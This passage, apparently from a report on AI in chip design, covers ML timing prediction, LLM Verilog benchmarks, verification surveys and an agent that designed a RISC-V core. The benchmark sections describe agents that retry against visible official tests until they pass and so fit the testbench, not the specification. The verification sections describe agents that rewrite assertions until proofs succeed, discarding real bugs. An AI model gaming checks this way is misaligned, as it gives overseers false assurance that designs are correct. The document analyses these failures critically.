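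AlphaEvolve's change may have made almost no difference to the finished chip, because Google's synthesis tools independently made the same simplification at a later stage. Google gave no figures for the area or power saved. The case is good evidence that an AI system can make a correct change to production hardware code, but very weak evidence that such changes improve chips.

Google has made stronger claims since then. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, the company now regularly uses the agent to optimise the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describes another circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it into the silicon. This sounds like a bigger change than removing spare bits, but the report gives no measurements for it.

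### Predicting timing and congestion

Machine learning can also forecast timing and congestion soon after engineers have written the RTL code, long before routing gives the exact answer.

A timing tool works through the netlist from inputs to outputs. A gate can produce its final output only after its last input has arrived, so

arrival time at a gate = the largest value, over all its inputs, of (arrival time at the previous gate + delay on the way).

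The delay is hard to predict because it depends on wires that do not exist yet. A graph network, like the one in AlphaChip, can learn to estimate it from finished layouts. The network takes in facts about each gate, such as its type and how many others it feeds, and predicts the slack at each register. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between its predictions and the timing tool's results.

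Congestion prediction works much the same way, but the target is the demand for wiring in each small area divided by the space available. A ratio above 1 means some wires will have to take a detour. If the components already have positions, the network can use them. Before placement, it has to rely on patterns in the netlist, such as a group of gates so heavily interconnected that a placement tool will probably put them close together.

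Researchers measure accuracy in several ways, and a good result on one measure can hide a serious weakness. A model that predicts every signal 50 picoseconds too early has a perfect correlation with the true values, because it ranks all the signals correctly. But it would give a signal that is 30 picoseconds late a slack of +20, and the engineers would miss the problem. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a line of code will cause congestion, a common measure is the F1 score:

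F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that the model finds. Suppose 10 lines in a file cause congestion, and a model flags 12 lines, 9 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90, and its F1 score is 0.82.

VeriLoC, a 2025 model, identifies lines of Verilog that cause timing and congestion problems, with F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.95. It uses a language model's internal representation of the code rather than a graph. Its average error in predicting results for whole modules was about 4%, compared with 14% to 18% for earlier methods. Youngman and colleagues mention fast power estimators with errors below 2%. These predictions are accurate enough to help engineers choose which of several versions of a design to run through the slow tools first.

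Accuracy often falls on unfamiliar designs. Chowdhury and colleagues measured this on a simpler task, predicting how many nodes would remain after a recipe. They tested three graph networks on recipes that were not in the training data. In a separate test, they trained the networks on 16 smaller designs and tested them on eight larger ones. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

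| Network | New recipes, familiar designs | New, larger designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 10.59 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.47 |

The first network's error was 16 times as high on the new designs as on familiar ones. The second network was the worst of the three on familiar designs but the best on new ones, so a user who tested only on familiar designs would have chosen the wrong network. The errors were consistently large for two of the new designs, an encryption circuit and a circuit that connects other blocks, probably because their graphs differed from those in the training data.

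Timing and congestion models can also become less accurate when a new manufacturing process changes gate and wire delays, or when a new version of the layout tool places the same netlist differently. Companies can reduce the problem by retraining on their own recent designs. A fair test should keep every version of a test design out of the training data, because a model that has memorized one version can do well on the next.

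### Rewriting a routing tool

Agents can edit layout tools as well as synthesis tools. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) presents a group of agents that rewrite VPR, a program that places and routes designs on FPGAs. An FPGA is a chip whose logic and connections users can configure after manufacture. The agents adapt VPR's code to one design at a time, and each change is scored by running the full program.

On five benchmark designs, the system reduced the delay of the slowest path by up to 9.8% and the amount of wire by up to 18.1%. The combined score, which also includes running time, improved by at most 2.7%. The system also did better than a program that only adjusted VPR's settings, with delays up to 6.0% shorter, even though that program could try more candidates. Many of the code changes also worked on other designs. The results may not carry over to routers for custom chips, which have to create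 every wire, because FPGA routers only connect existing wires.

### Searching for an accelerator architecture

Designers choose the architecture before all of these steps, and that choice can matter more than any of them. An accelerator for AI models has an array of multipliers, some fast memory on the chip, and much larger but slower memory outside it. Designers have to divide a limited area between multipliers and fast memory. They also need a software schedule, which sets the order of calculations and which data stay on the chip.

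An accelerator's memory size, number of multipliers and schedule depend on each other. Suppose a chip multiplies two n × n matrices in b × b tiles. It must hold two input tiles and one result tile, or 3b² numbers, and read about 2n³/b numbers from off-chip memory. With n = 1,024 and b = 64, it holds 12,288 numbers and makes about 34 million reads. Doubling b to 128 halves the reads to about 17 million but takes four times as much on-chip memory, which leaves less area for multipliers. If a search tested the larger memory with a schedule written for small tiles, the extra memory would seem useless, so a joint search changes the memory and the schedule together.

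*A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda et al., 2022) describes FAST, a Google system that searched over a chip's multipliers and memories, the schedule, and how the software merges operations. In simulation, chips designed for a single AI model delivered on average 3.7 times the performance of Google's TPU v3 for the same power limit, and a chip designed for a group of models delivered 2.4 times as much as the TPU v3. Part of the advantage comes from specialisation, because FAST's chips only had to run a few trained models, while the TPU v3 also had to train models and handle ones that Google's engineers had not yet developed.

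Simulations can be slow, so Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues reused old ones in *Data-Driven Offline Optimization for Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (2022). Their method, PRIME, trains a neural network on records of earlier simulations and then searches for designs that the network predicts will perform well. With an ordinary network, the search would find designs whose performance is overestimated, so PRIME looks for such designs during training and lowers their predicted performance. It also trains on designs that proved impossible to build or run. Its designs were 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as those from searches that ran new simulations, and it needed at least 93% less simulation time.

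In *ArchGym* (2023), Krishnan, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues ran more than 21,000 experiments with several search methods, including reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to choose the next candidate. No method was consistently better than the others. With enough attempts and good settings, each could find a design that met the target, but the results varied widely with the settings. Researchers who carefully tune their own method but run its rivals with default settings can therefore report a large but meaningless lead.

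Language-model agents now do some of this work. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better cache replacement policies, which are rules for choosing what to remove from a small, fast memory when it is full. This previously took months of concerted human effort.

The simulator remains the weak point of architecture search. It may leave out delays that occur when several parts of the chip need the same memory, or use a clock speed that the finished layout cannot reach. A search that tries thousands of designs will tend to pick the ones that benefit most from such errors. Suppose 1,000 designs are all equally fast, and the simulator's estimates have random errors of typically 5%. The best-looking design will then appear about 16% faster than average. Researchers can remove much of this error by retesting the winner with a slower, more detailed simulator that was not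 used in the search. Equivalence checking cannot catch these errors, because two architectures can compute the same results and still differ greatly in speed.

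## Tests of language models that write hardware code

Language models can also write the RTL code that synthesis and layout tools start from. The user gives the model a specification, usually a page or two of English with the names of the inputs and outputs, and sometimes existing code to change or reuse. The model predicts the new code piece by piece, based on patterns from its training. This process doesn't run the circuit, so a simulator or another tool has to check whether the code works.

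### From a specification to code

Take this short specification:

> The module keeps a running total of the numbers it receives. A transfer happens at a clock tick when `valid` and `ready` are both 1, and the sender holds the number until then. If `reset` is 1 at a tick, the total becomes 0.

A model might write:

```verilog
always @(posedge clock)
  if (reset)      total <= 0;
  else if (valid) total <= total + value;
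```

This code compiles, and a synthesis tool can turn it into gates. But it adds the number on every tick when `valid` is 1, even if `ready` is 0. If the number 5 waits for two ticks and transfers on the third, the total goes up by 15 instead of 5. The condition should be `valid && ready`. A test that keeps `ready` at 1 would miss the mistake.

In a larger design, such a mistake can take a while to affect the output. In *AIChipBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a small accelerator that stores a result twice if the next module is busy. Its stored data were wrong from the second transfer, but it did not output a wrong word until the sixth.

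In hardware, all the blocks act at once, and a correct value that arrives one tick late can break the block that needs it. The model also has to choose the width of every signal. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* that specifications often leave such details open. The specification above, for example, does not give the width of the total. An 8-bit total would go back to 0 after 255.

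Code can also pass its tests and still make a poor circuit. In *ChipArc*, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) had the language model Kimi K3 write an encryption accelerator. The first version passed all its tests but could run at only about 49 MHz, partly because it did each division in a single clock cycle. After agents reworked it using feedback from synthesis and layout tools, it ran at about 680 MHz and its logic took up 68% less area. An experienced engineer would probably have started with a better design. Youngman and colleagues cite a smaller difference for correct machine-written designs, which took up 11% to 38% more area than designs optimised by people.

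Models have these weaknesses partly because they have little hardware code to learn from. *ChipBench* (2026) lists three public Verilog training sets, with about 50,000, 87,000 and 692,000 samples.

### How the tests score an answer

In a typical test, the model gets a specification and the required names of the inputs and outputs. The testers compile its code and simulate it with a testbench that the model has not seen. The code fails if any output is wrong. In *NL2GDS*, Eland, Thiyagalingam and colleagues (2026) tested several models on a hard task with 200,000 checks. Code from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 passed 99.88% of them but still failed about 240.

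A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so testers often collect several. The standard measure, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n collected answers pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. Suppose 3 of 10 answers pass. For one try, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 30%. For five tries, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

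Ten answers are a small sample, so the 92% is a rough estimate. If each answer really has a 30% chance of being correct, five new ones will include a correct answer about 83% of the time. The formula gives 83% on average over many repeats, because some repeats produce more than three correct answers and others fewer.

A high pass@5 helps only if someone can tell which answer is correct, so many researchers report pass@1. For an agent, pass@1 usually counts only the final design it submits, which may have taken dozens of attempts.

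Scores also depend on the testers' settings. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) first limited each answer to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text). Some models reached the limit before writing any usable code. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, one model went from 28 to 43 correct answers out of 60 and from fifth place to first. Other conditions also changed between the two runs, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

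### The main tests and the newest scores

VerilogEval and RTLLM were the standard early tests. VerilogEval, from NVIDIA, has 156 tasks that involve writing small modules, such as a counter or a simple controller. RTLLM, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, started with 29 designs and now has 50.

VerilogEval and RTLLM have both become much easier for new models. *RTL-BenchMT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 26% for OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 and 69% for GPT-4o on the second version of VerilogEval. *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.3% on VerilogEval in one try, and 81.3% on RTLLM.

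*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced CVDP, a harder test that NVIDIA created because the early ones left little room for improvement. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, of which 783 passed quality checks. Of these, 358 involve writing or changing RTL code, 47 involve fixing bugs, 255 involve writing parts of testbenches or assertions (statements that must always hold), and 123 involve answering questions about existing code.

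The best model in 2025 passed 34% of CVDP's single-prompt code generation problems on one try. Without the testbench and assertion tasks, its score was about 43%. In late 2026, Kimi K3 passed 60% of 302 problems of the same kinds with its first draft, and 95% after repairs.

AIChipBench sets a much larger task, in which agents write the RTL code for an accelerator that runs a language model. They either start from little more than a list of connections or adapt a working accelerator. The reference designs range from 6,843 to 31,884 lines. An agent gets 5 to 30 hours, depending on the task, and can run public tests as it works. Hidden tests then check the final design. OpenAI's Sol 5.6 passed them in 61% of attempts, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in 56%, OpenAI's Astra 6 in 50% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in 48%.

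The table gives results from November 2026. The last column matters because a system that has access to the official test results can keep trying until it passes.

| Test | Tasks | Work | Result | Official results visible during work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 156 | Write a small module | 93.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol with repairs | No |
| RTLLM v2.0 | 50 | Write a module | 86.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol with repairs | No |
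| CVDP, single-prompt tasks | 302 | Write, change or debug code | 286 solved, Kimi K3 agents | Yes |
| CVDP, large repositories | 75 | Mostly debugging | 73 solved, Kimi K3 agents | Yes |
| ChipBench, writing tasks | 43 | Write more complex modules | 38 solved on average, Kimi K3 agents | Yes |
| AIChipBench | 12 | Build or adapt an accelerator | 48% to 61% of attempts | Public tests only |

Yu and colleagues reached 100% on VerilogEval, RTLLM, ChipBench and nine CVDP categories with GPT-5.3, counting one faulty ChipBench task as solved. Their agent kept revising its designs until they passed the official tests. On CVDP's code completion tasks, it passed 3% in the first round and needed 82 more rounds to pass the rest. The researchers do not consider hardware design solved.

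### Training and repair

Researchers can fine-tune a general model on hardware code. They collect Verilog, remove duplicates and files that do not compile, and pair the rest with descriptions, which another language model often writes. Pan and colleagues list a score of 54.4% on the first version of VerilogEval for OriGen, a fine-tuned model with seven billion weights, and 51.3% for GPT-4o. This is a good result for a small model, but Wang, Liu and colleagues measured 67.3% for GPT-4o on the same test, so the two GPT-4o scores differ by more than OriGen's lead. General models have since scored much higher, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.8%.

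Reinforcement learning can use a simulator to check a model's code. The model writes several answers, and the reward depends on whether they compile and pass simulation. It can also depend on the circuit's area or speed after synthesis. *Kolpona* (2026), which presents a rival system, compares published results for ChipMATE, which uses a four-billion-weight model trained this way, with results for Qwen3.8-27B, a general model almost seven times as large. ChipMATE scored 75.0% on VerilogEval and 74.6% on RTLLM, while the larger model scored 73.1% and 66.0% without tools. Training does not account for the whole gain, because ChipMATE also writes a second version of each design in Python and compares the two. On CVDP's specification-to-code tasks, the larger model scored higher, 37.2% to 32.1%.

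In a repair loop, a compiler or simulator reports an error, the model edits the code, and the tool runs again. Liu, Han and colleagues surveyed 115 design agents and found that 64 use a repair loop, 22 use fine-tuning and only three train the language model by reinforcement learning. RTLFixer, an early repair loop, raised the share of code that compiled from 73% to 93%.

The kind of feedback agents receive greatly affects their success. Wang, Li and colleagues gave agents the same three accelerator tasks with three kinds of error report, with 384 attempts for each kind. When agents saw only wrong outputs, 144 designs passed the hidden tests. When agents also learned that some stored data were wrong, 208 passed. When they learned the location of the first wrong stored value, 295 passed. Agents spent about the same total time in all three cases.

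A repair loop can also get stuck on a bad design. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues compared starting over with making more repairs, under the same nominal budget, on 18 cases in which a first round of repairs had failed. Starting over solved 12 cases, while further repairs solved five.

### Leaked tests and weak testbenches

A model may recall answers to public tests from its training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues checked for this by rewording the specifications without changing their meaning. Scores fell by 9.6% for CodeV, a model fine-tuned on Verilog, but only slightly for GPT-4o. This suggests that CodeV had partly learned the test's wording, and that its original score doesn't reliably predict how it would perform on new tasks.

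CVDP withholds its reference solutions to limit leakage. *NotSoTiny* (2025) instead renews its tasks regularly. It also uses formal equivalence checking to catch errors that a testbench misses.

Researchers can measure a testbench's quality by planting small faults in a correct design, such as a reversed comparison, and counting how many the testbench catches. Bhadra did this for 46 RTLLM designs. For 72% of them, the testbench caught fewer than 95% of the faults, and three testbenches caught none. Two of those three even missed a main output that was always the opposite of the correct value.

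Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues found similar problems in CVDP, whose testbenches caught 74% of planted faults. They also examined 448 of their own agents' designs that had passed, and found that at least 31 (7%) were wrong. One was a network receiver that still marked every valid packet as faulty, the bug the agent was supposed to fix. Only 216 of the designs had a reference for comparison, and these accounted for 28 of the errors, so the true error rate is probably closer to 13% than to 7%. When they added tests built from these errors, the agents' score fell from 286 to 275 on the 302 single-prompt problems, and from 73 to 64 on the 75 repository tasks.

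Faulty tasks can also make a test too strict. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that between 4% and 10% of the tasks they examined in VerilogEval, RTLLM and CVDP were flawed or ambiguous. Some do not specify whether a reset should take effect immediately or at the next clock tick, but the testbench accepts only one, so a reasonable design that uses the other fails.

A repair loop that sees the official test results can try different versions of the code until one passes. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) warns that such systems may fit the testbench rather than the specification. Perfect scores on tests with known flaws, such as the scores Yu and colleagues reported, are therefore weaker evidence than the 93.1% that GPT-5.6 Sol reached on VerilogEval guided only by its own tests.

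### From modules to large designs

Design size alone is less of a barrier than it was. Youngman and colleagues cite complete failure on designs longer than about 3,500 lines, but agents in AIChipBench have since built working accelerators several times that size. CVDP's 75 repository tasks also involve large code bases, with a median of about 17,000 lines, and don't specify which files to edit.

Agents are still much less reliable on large designs than on small ones. In AIChipBench, they succeeded in 71% to 80% of attempts to build a small four-layer accelerator from a list of connections. They succeeded in 26% to 40% of attempts to build full-size accelerators, and each success took 46 to 184 hours of agent time, including time spent on failed attempts. When agents had a working accelerator to adapt, they succeeded in 48% to 79% of attempts. Much industrial work also starts from an earlier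 design, so this last range may be the most relevant to companies.

Even the accepted accelerators often had bugs. Wang, Li and colleagues retested 69 of them with new inputs and conditions, and 45 made at least one error within the number of steps the original tests covered. The designs handled 96% of the new test sequences correctly. Most of the failures occurred when the memory was slow to respond, after a reset during operation, or when the accelerator started with data already stored. Only nine of the 85 failed sequences involved only new inputs. A chip runs under such conditions for years, so an error in a few percent of short tests would be serious.

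AIChipBench is also easier than industrial work in one respect. Agents can query a program that gives the exact correct output and stored data at every step. On a new commercial design, engineers may have to write that program themselves, from a specification that is incomplete or still changing.

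## Surveys and experiments on AI in hardware verification

Verification takes an average of 49% of project time for custom chips and 51% for FPGAs, according to Siemens Verification Academy, the training site of Siemens EDA. These figures come from the main survey of the field, which Siemens EDA, one of the largest sellers of chip design software, commissions from the Wilson Research Group roughly every two years. The newest edition, the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, came out in September 2026 and had 604 participants, of whom 320 work on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs. If AI halved verification time and nothing else changed, a custom chip project would be about a quarter shorter.

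### How often the first chip works

Only 5% of the custom chip participants reported that their first silicon worked without a respin. Among the FPGA participants, 98% reported that at least one non-trivial bug had reached production.

| Edition | First chips that worked | Source of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Typical before 2022 | About 30% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | Sample provider |
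| 2026 | 5% | Sample provider |

The figures up to 2022 come from Siemens, and the later ones from its Verification Academy. The organisers changed how they recruit respondents in 2024, and Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises caution in comparing results across that change. The earlier recruitment lists included members of the Verification Academy, whereas the organisers now use a sample provider that screens people on their experience. The drop from 24% to 14.4% may therefore partly reflect a different group of respondents.

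The drop from 14.4% to 5% should be more reliable, but Siemens has given two accounts of the 2024 edition. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* says the company sampled that year's 597 participants from several industry lists. If that is right, the latest drop also spans a change in survey method.

Chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop, since the sampling error on a 5% result from 320 people is only two or three percentage points. A different mix of projects could explain it. The 2026 edition had many participants from processor and AI accelerator projects, which are hard to get right. As a hypothetical example, if 2% of accelerators and 20% of other chips worked first time, raising accelerators from 30% to 80% of the sample would lower the overall rate from 14.6% to 5.6%, without either kind of project getting worse.

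A respin is also not always a failure. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a rival of Siemens, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. In the same article, Matt Graham of Cadence describes companies that used to design one chip every 18 months and now design four or five a year, without hiring to match.

Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Harry Foster, who leads the study, also lists firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing as causes, and stresses that the data do not establish a single cause for the decline. In an earlier edition, logic and functional flaws accounted for about half of failures, according to the industry site SemiWiki. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reported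 that their share was stable or falling in 2024, while errors in yield, reliability, safety and security were rising. Better checking of RTL code would do little to improve poor yield.

Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits if customers believe that verification is in trouble. It also wrote the 2024 survey questions and analysed the answers. The company has taken some precautions. The 2007 and 2010 surveys were blind, according to Siemens (2013), and in 2024 the organisers left out the Siemens account team's customer list. The survey is useful evidence of what engineers experience, but it cannot show that a particular tool prevents respins. Clarke reports that projects using formal verification had fewer respins, but those projects may also have had larger budgets or more experienced staff.

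The 2026 edition was the first to include questions about AI. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants use it beyond trials, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly into their verification work. The question covered older machine learning and optimisation methods as well as language models, so the first figure does not show how many teams use agents. The most common uses are finding the causes of failures, writing tests and analysing coverage. Participants named integration with existing tools, data quality and trust, rather than cost, as the main barriers.

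### Random tests and formal proof

Engineers do much of their verification by simulating the design with random tests. They write rules for legal inputs, and a program generates many inputs that follow those rules. The testbench records which behaviours have occurred. Coverage closure is the work of reaching the last behaviours that the tests have not yet exercised.

It is slow because some behaviours are rare. If a random test triggers a behaviour with probability p, then

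chance of seeing it at least once in n tests = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one test in a hundred triggers a behaviour, 299 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it. If only one in a million does, a 95% chance requires about 3 million tests, and after a million there is still a 37% chance that the behaviour has not appeared. A team would need about 7.6 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing all of 100 independent behaviours this rare.

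The right settings can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to trigger a rare event. Suppose a queue overflows only if the receiver is busy for 20 clock cycles in a row, and each test lasts 20 cycles. If the receiver is randomly busy half the time, the chance of an overflow in each test is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. If an engineer makes it busy 90% of the time, the chance rises to 12%, and 24 tests give a 95% chance of at least one overflow. But it is hard to know which of hundreds of settings to change.

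Formal proof covers every possible input instead of a sample. An engineer writes an assertion, such as this one in SystemVerilog:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clock) request |-> ##[1:3] grant);
```

A design rule might require `grant` to be 1 at one of the next three clock ticks whenever `request` is 1. A formal tool returns either a counterexample, which engineers can replay in a simulator, or a proof that no sequence of inputs breaks the rule. On a large design, the tool may run out of time or memory first.

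Many proofs use induction. The tool shows that a statement is true after reset, and that if it is true at one tick, it is also true at the next. For example, a four-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each tick can never equal 7. Induction on that statement alone fails, because a counter at 5 would move to 7 and the statement doesn't rule out 5. The engineer has to supply an invariant, a helper statement that is always true, in this case that the counter is even. That is easy to prove, and the original statement follows from it. Finding invariants for a real processor can take an expert a long time.

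### Choosing tests and tracing failures

Machine learning can help with coverage closure. A model trained on the settings of earlier tests and the behaviours they triggered can suggest settings likely to trigger new behaviours. The training data contain no examples of a behaviour that has never occurred, so the model needs a measure of how close each test came to triggering it. In the queue example, that could be the largest number of consecutive busy cycles. A test that reached 17 is a better starting point than one that reached 4.

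A language model can also read the RTL code and work out which inputs would run a line that earlier tests missed. Liu and colleagues describe two such systems in their survey of design agents. VerilogReader reached nearly 100% line coverage on a controller with 16 states after generating 20 inputs. COTIA combines a language model with concolic testing, in which a solver calculates inputs that reach unexplored parts of the code. On one small benchmark circuit, it took nearly 95% less time than conventional concolic testing. Controllers of this size are much easier to cover than the rare interactions between blocks that delay coverage closure on a large chip.

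Engineers rerun their tests after each change to a design, and a model can rank the tests by how likely they are to fail. The model might use the files that changed, past failures and the parts of the design that each test exercises. Suppose 10 of 1,000 one-minute tests would fail. In random order, the first failure appears after about 91 minutes on average. If the model's top 20 tests include five that fail, the first failure appears after about four minutes on average, even if those 20 run in random order. Reordering the tests is safe as long as all of them still run. Skipping the low-ranked tests would save more computing, but could miss a bug unlike any seen before.

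One bug can cause hundreds of failures. A model can group failures with similar error messages and signal histories, so that engineers investigate each group once. To trace a bug, an engineer or agent starts at a wrong output, finds the signals that determined it and works back through earlier clock cycles to the first wrong value. Youngman and colleagues report that an agent raised pass rates by more than 25 percentage points by tracing signals through the structure of the code rather than searching its text.

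### Writing assertions, testbenches and proof steps

To write an assertion, a language model has to turn a sentence into a precise statement about signals and clock cycles. The system usually gives the model the specification and a list of signal names, and a formal tool checks the result. If the tool rejects the syntax or finds a counterexample, the model can try again. But a counterexample may come from an error in either the assertion or the design, so an agent that always rewrites the assertion until the proof succeeds will discard evidence of real bugs.

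A proof can also succeed without showing much about the design. If the inputs are set up so that `request` is never 1, the assertion above is always true. It also holds for a design that gives one grant for two requests, because a grant at tick 3 can satisfy it for requests at both tick 1 and tick 2. Engineers therefore check that the triggering condition can occur and that the assertions together cover the intended behaviour. One common measure of coverage is the share of the circuit that can influence the signals in the assertions, although a high share doesn't mean that the assertions check most of what the circuit should do. Liu and colleagues report 97% on this measure for a system called AssertLLM, with 88% of its assertions correct.

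A testbench is more work, since it needs inputs, code to drive them into the design and a way to work out the right outputs. Large projects use the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), a standard way of building testbenches from reusable parts. UVM involves a lot of repetitive code, which language models are well suited to writing. Working out the expected outputs is harder, because the model has to understand the specification as well as a designer would. In 2025, models did worse on the test-writing tasks in NVIDIA's CVDP benchmark than on its code-writing tasks.

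Proof steps are the safest of these outputs to automate. Liu and colleagues describe a system in which a language model proposes invariants one at a time, and a solver must prove each one before the system uses it. A wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot make a false statement pass. The researchers demonstrated it on an adder and a multiplier, both far smaller than the designs engineers most need help with.

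### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues collected the results in the table from academic papers. The baselines are those the developers chose.

| System | What it writes | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectBench | Testbenches from a specification | AutoBench, an earlier system | 70.1% passed, compared with 52.2% |
| PRO-V-R1 (2026) | Test inputs and expected outputs | An earlier method | 57.7% correct, compared with 25.7% |
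| ChatTest (2026) | Testbenches for 20 complex designs | An earlier method | 2.28 times the line coverage |
| UVMarvel (2026) | UVM testbenches | Work that took "days" | 95.7% code coverage in 4.5 hours |
| ChatSVA | Assertions from a specification | An earlier method | 96.1% correct, up 33.3 points |

CorrectBench used GPT-4o, which passed only 33.3% of the time when it wrote the testbench directly, so most of the improvement came from checking and correcting the first attempt. A newer model would probably start with a much higher pass rate, and the same procedure might help it less.

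PRO-V-R1 more than doubled its baseline's correctness, but scored only 34.0% on robust fault detection, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. Fault detection matters more than coverage for judging a testbench. ChatTest's 2.28-fold gain in line coverage is less impressive than it looks, because coverage cannot exceed 100%. The gain therefore suggests that the baseline covered no more than about 44% of the lines, which few professional teams would accept.

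UVMarvel's figures are closer to what a company needs, but "days" is a vague baseline. Youngman and colleagues cite 87% to 90% coverage for another UVM system. As the random-test calculation shows, the last 4% to 13% of coverage can take far longer than the rest, so these systems may save much less than 90% of the work.

Vendors' claims are harder to assess. A testimonial in eeNews Europe's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* credits Siemens' Questa One software with saving weeks of engineering time by writing assertions, and days by first running the tests most likely to fail. It does not give the design's size or how long the work took before. Youngman and colleagues cite a 2026 Cadence talk that claimed at least tenfold savings in effort across code writing, simulation and formal verification. These savings may be real on the chosen tasks, but the companies have not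 published controlled comparisons that would show how typical they are.

### When the design and the test share a mistake

One objection to all of these systems is that a model that misreads the specification can write both a wrong design and a test that accepts it. Suppose a lock must shut down after three wrong passwords in a row. A model overlooks "in a row" and writes a circuit that counts all wrong passwords. It then writes a test that enters one wrong password, a correct one and two more wrong ones, and checks that the lock shuts down. The circuit passes this test.

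More testing of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The tests could reach 100% coverage and still miss it, and a formal tool could prove an assertion that contains the same mistake. Planting faults in the circuit would not help either, because the tests would detect any departure from the wrong behaviour.

The risk is greater when the model writes tests from the RTL code, since it may treat an existing bug as intended behavior. Liu and colleagues reviewed 12 systems that generate verification material from RTL code, and none takes an independent reference design or model as an explicit input. They also point out that ChipModeler, which writes a reference model to compare with the RTL code, could repeat an omission if the same language model and prompt produced both.

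People misread specifications too. Schirrmeister interpreted the 2024 survey as showing that 70% of respins came from misunderstood specification changes, but he was summarizing it aloud and works for a competitor of Siemens. Because people misread specifications, chip companies commonly have different engineers write the design and the tests, and the same principle can apply to AI.

One way to reduce shared misreadings of the specification is to use different models for the design and the tests, and to keep each from seeing the other's work. If each model misreads 10% of specifications and their mistakes are independent, both will misread only 1%. If the second model shares half of the first one's misreadings, both will misread 5%. Models trained on similar text may well misread the same ambiguous sentence. Agents running on the same model are even less independent, so their agreement is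 weak evidence that they have understood the specification.

Formal checks help most when the rule comes from a source other than the model. Engineers can require that a queue never overflows or that two blocks never write to the same memory location at once, without relying on the model's interpretation of the chip's purpose. Industry standards for connecting blocks also come with rules that others have already written and tested. An existing design known to be correct is even better, because equivalence checking can compare the whole behaviour of the two designs, but a new design usually has no such reference. None of these checks would catch the faulty lock unless someone had separately written down the rule about consecutive errors.

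The remaining option is human review of the specification, which doesn't require an engineer to read all of the generated code. The model can list its interpretation as short examples, such as "wrong, right, wrong, wrong: the lock shuts down", and someone who knows the purpose of the chip can spot a mistake in seconds. Reviewers can also ask the model to list ambiguous sentences in the specification before it writes anything. Reviewing the specification is probably the most effective use of an engineer's time, because a correction at this stage fixes both the design and its tests.

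Reviewers can only check requirements that someone has written down. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail even though every block passed its tests, the formal proofs succeeded and the software started correctly in emulation (running the design on special hardware before manufacture). The fault lies in an interaction between parts that belonged to different teams, such as power control and firmware, and nobody had stated the requirement for that interaction until the finished chip violated it.

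## Demonstrations of AI agents designing whole chips

An agent can link the steps described so far, from writing RTL code to producing a layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe a system from their start-up, Verkor, that took 12 hours to turn a 219-word document into the layout of a small processor called VerCore. VerCore follows RISC-V, a free standard for the instructions a processor carries out.

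### How an agent runs the design flow

Verkor's document specified the instruction set, the connections to memory, a five-stage structure and a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz. The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it, partly by tracing instructions through the planned circuit one clock cycle at a time. Next it wrote the Verilog and a testbench for each block, and revised the block until it passed. It then joined the blocks and ran whole programs on the simulated processor. Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator, provided the correct results for comparison.

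In one test, the processor stored its third value in register 5 instead of register 2. The agent converted the simulator's record of every signal into a table and wrote a short Python program to search it. The processor had fetched the instruction after a jump, as intended, but failed to cancel it. The agent traced the fault to the logic that discards such instructions, proposed a fix and tested again.

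Once the programs ran correctly, the agent read timing reports and changed the RTL code to shorten the slowest paths. It took several versions through layout to find the fastest. The best reached 1.48 GHz in an academic 7 nm process, 7.5% below the target. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011.

### Where errors pass from one stage to the next

A mistake that no check covers passes into the next stage. Verkor's document required the processor to average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Without that requirement, the agent sometimes designed a processor that was much slower at branches. Comparing the processor's results with Spike's would not have revealed the problem, because the results were still correct.

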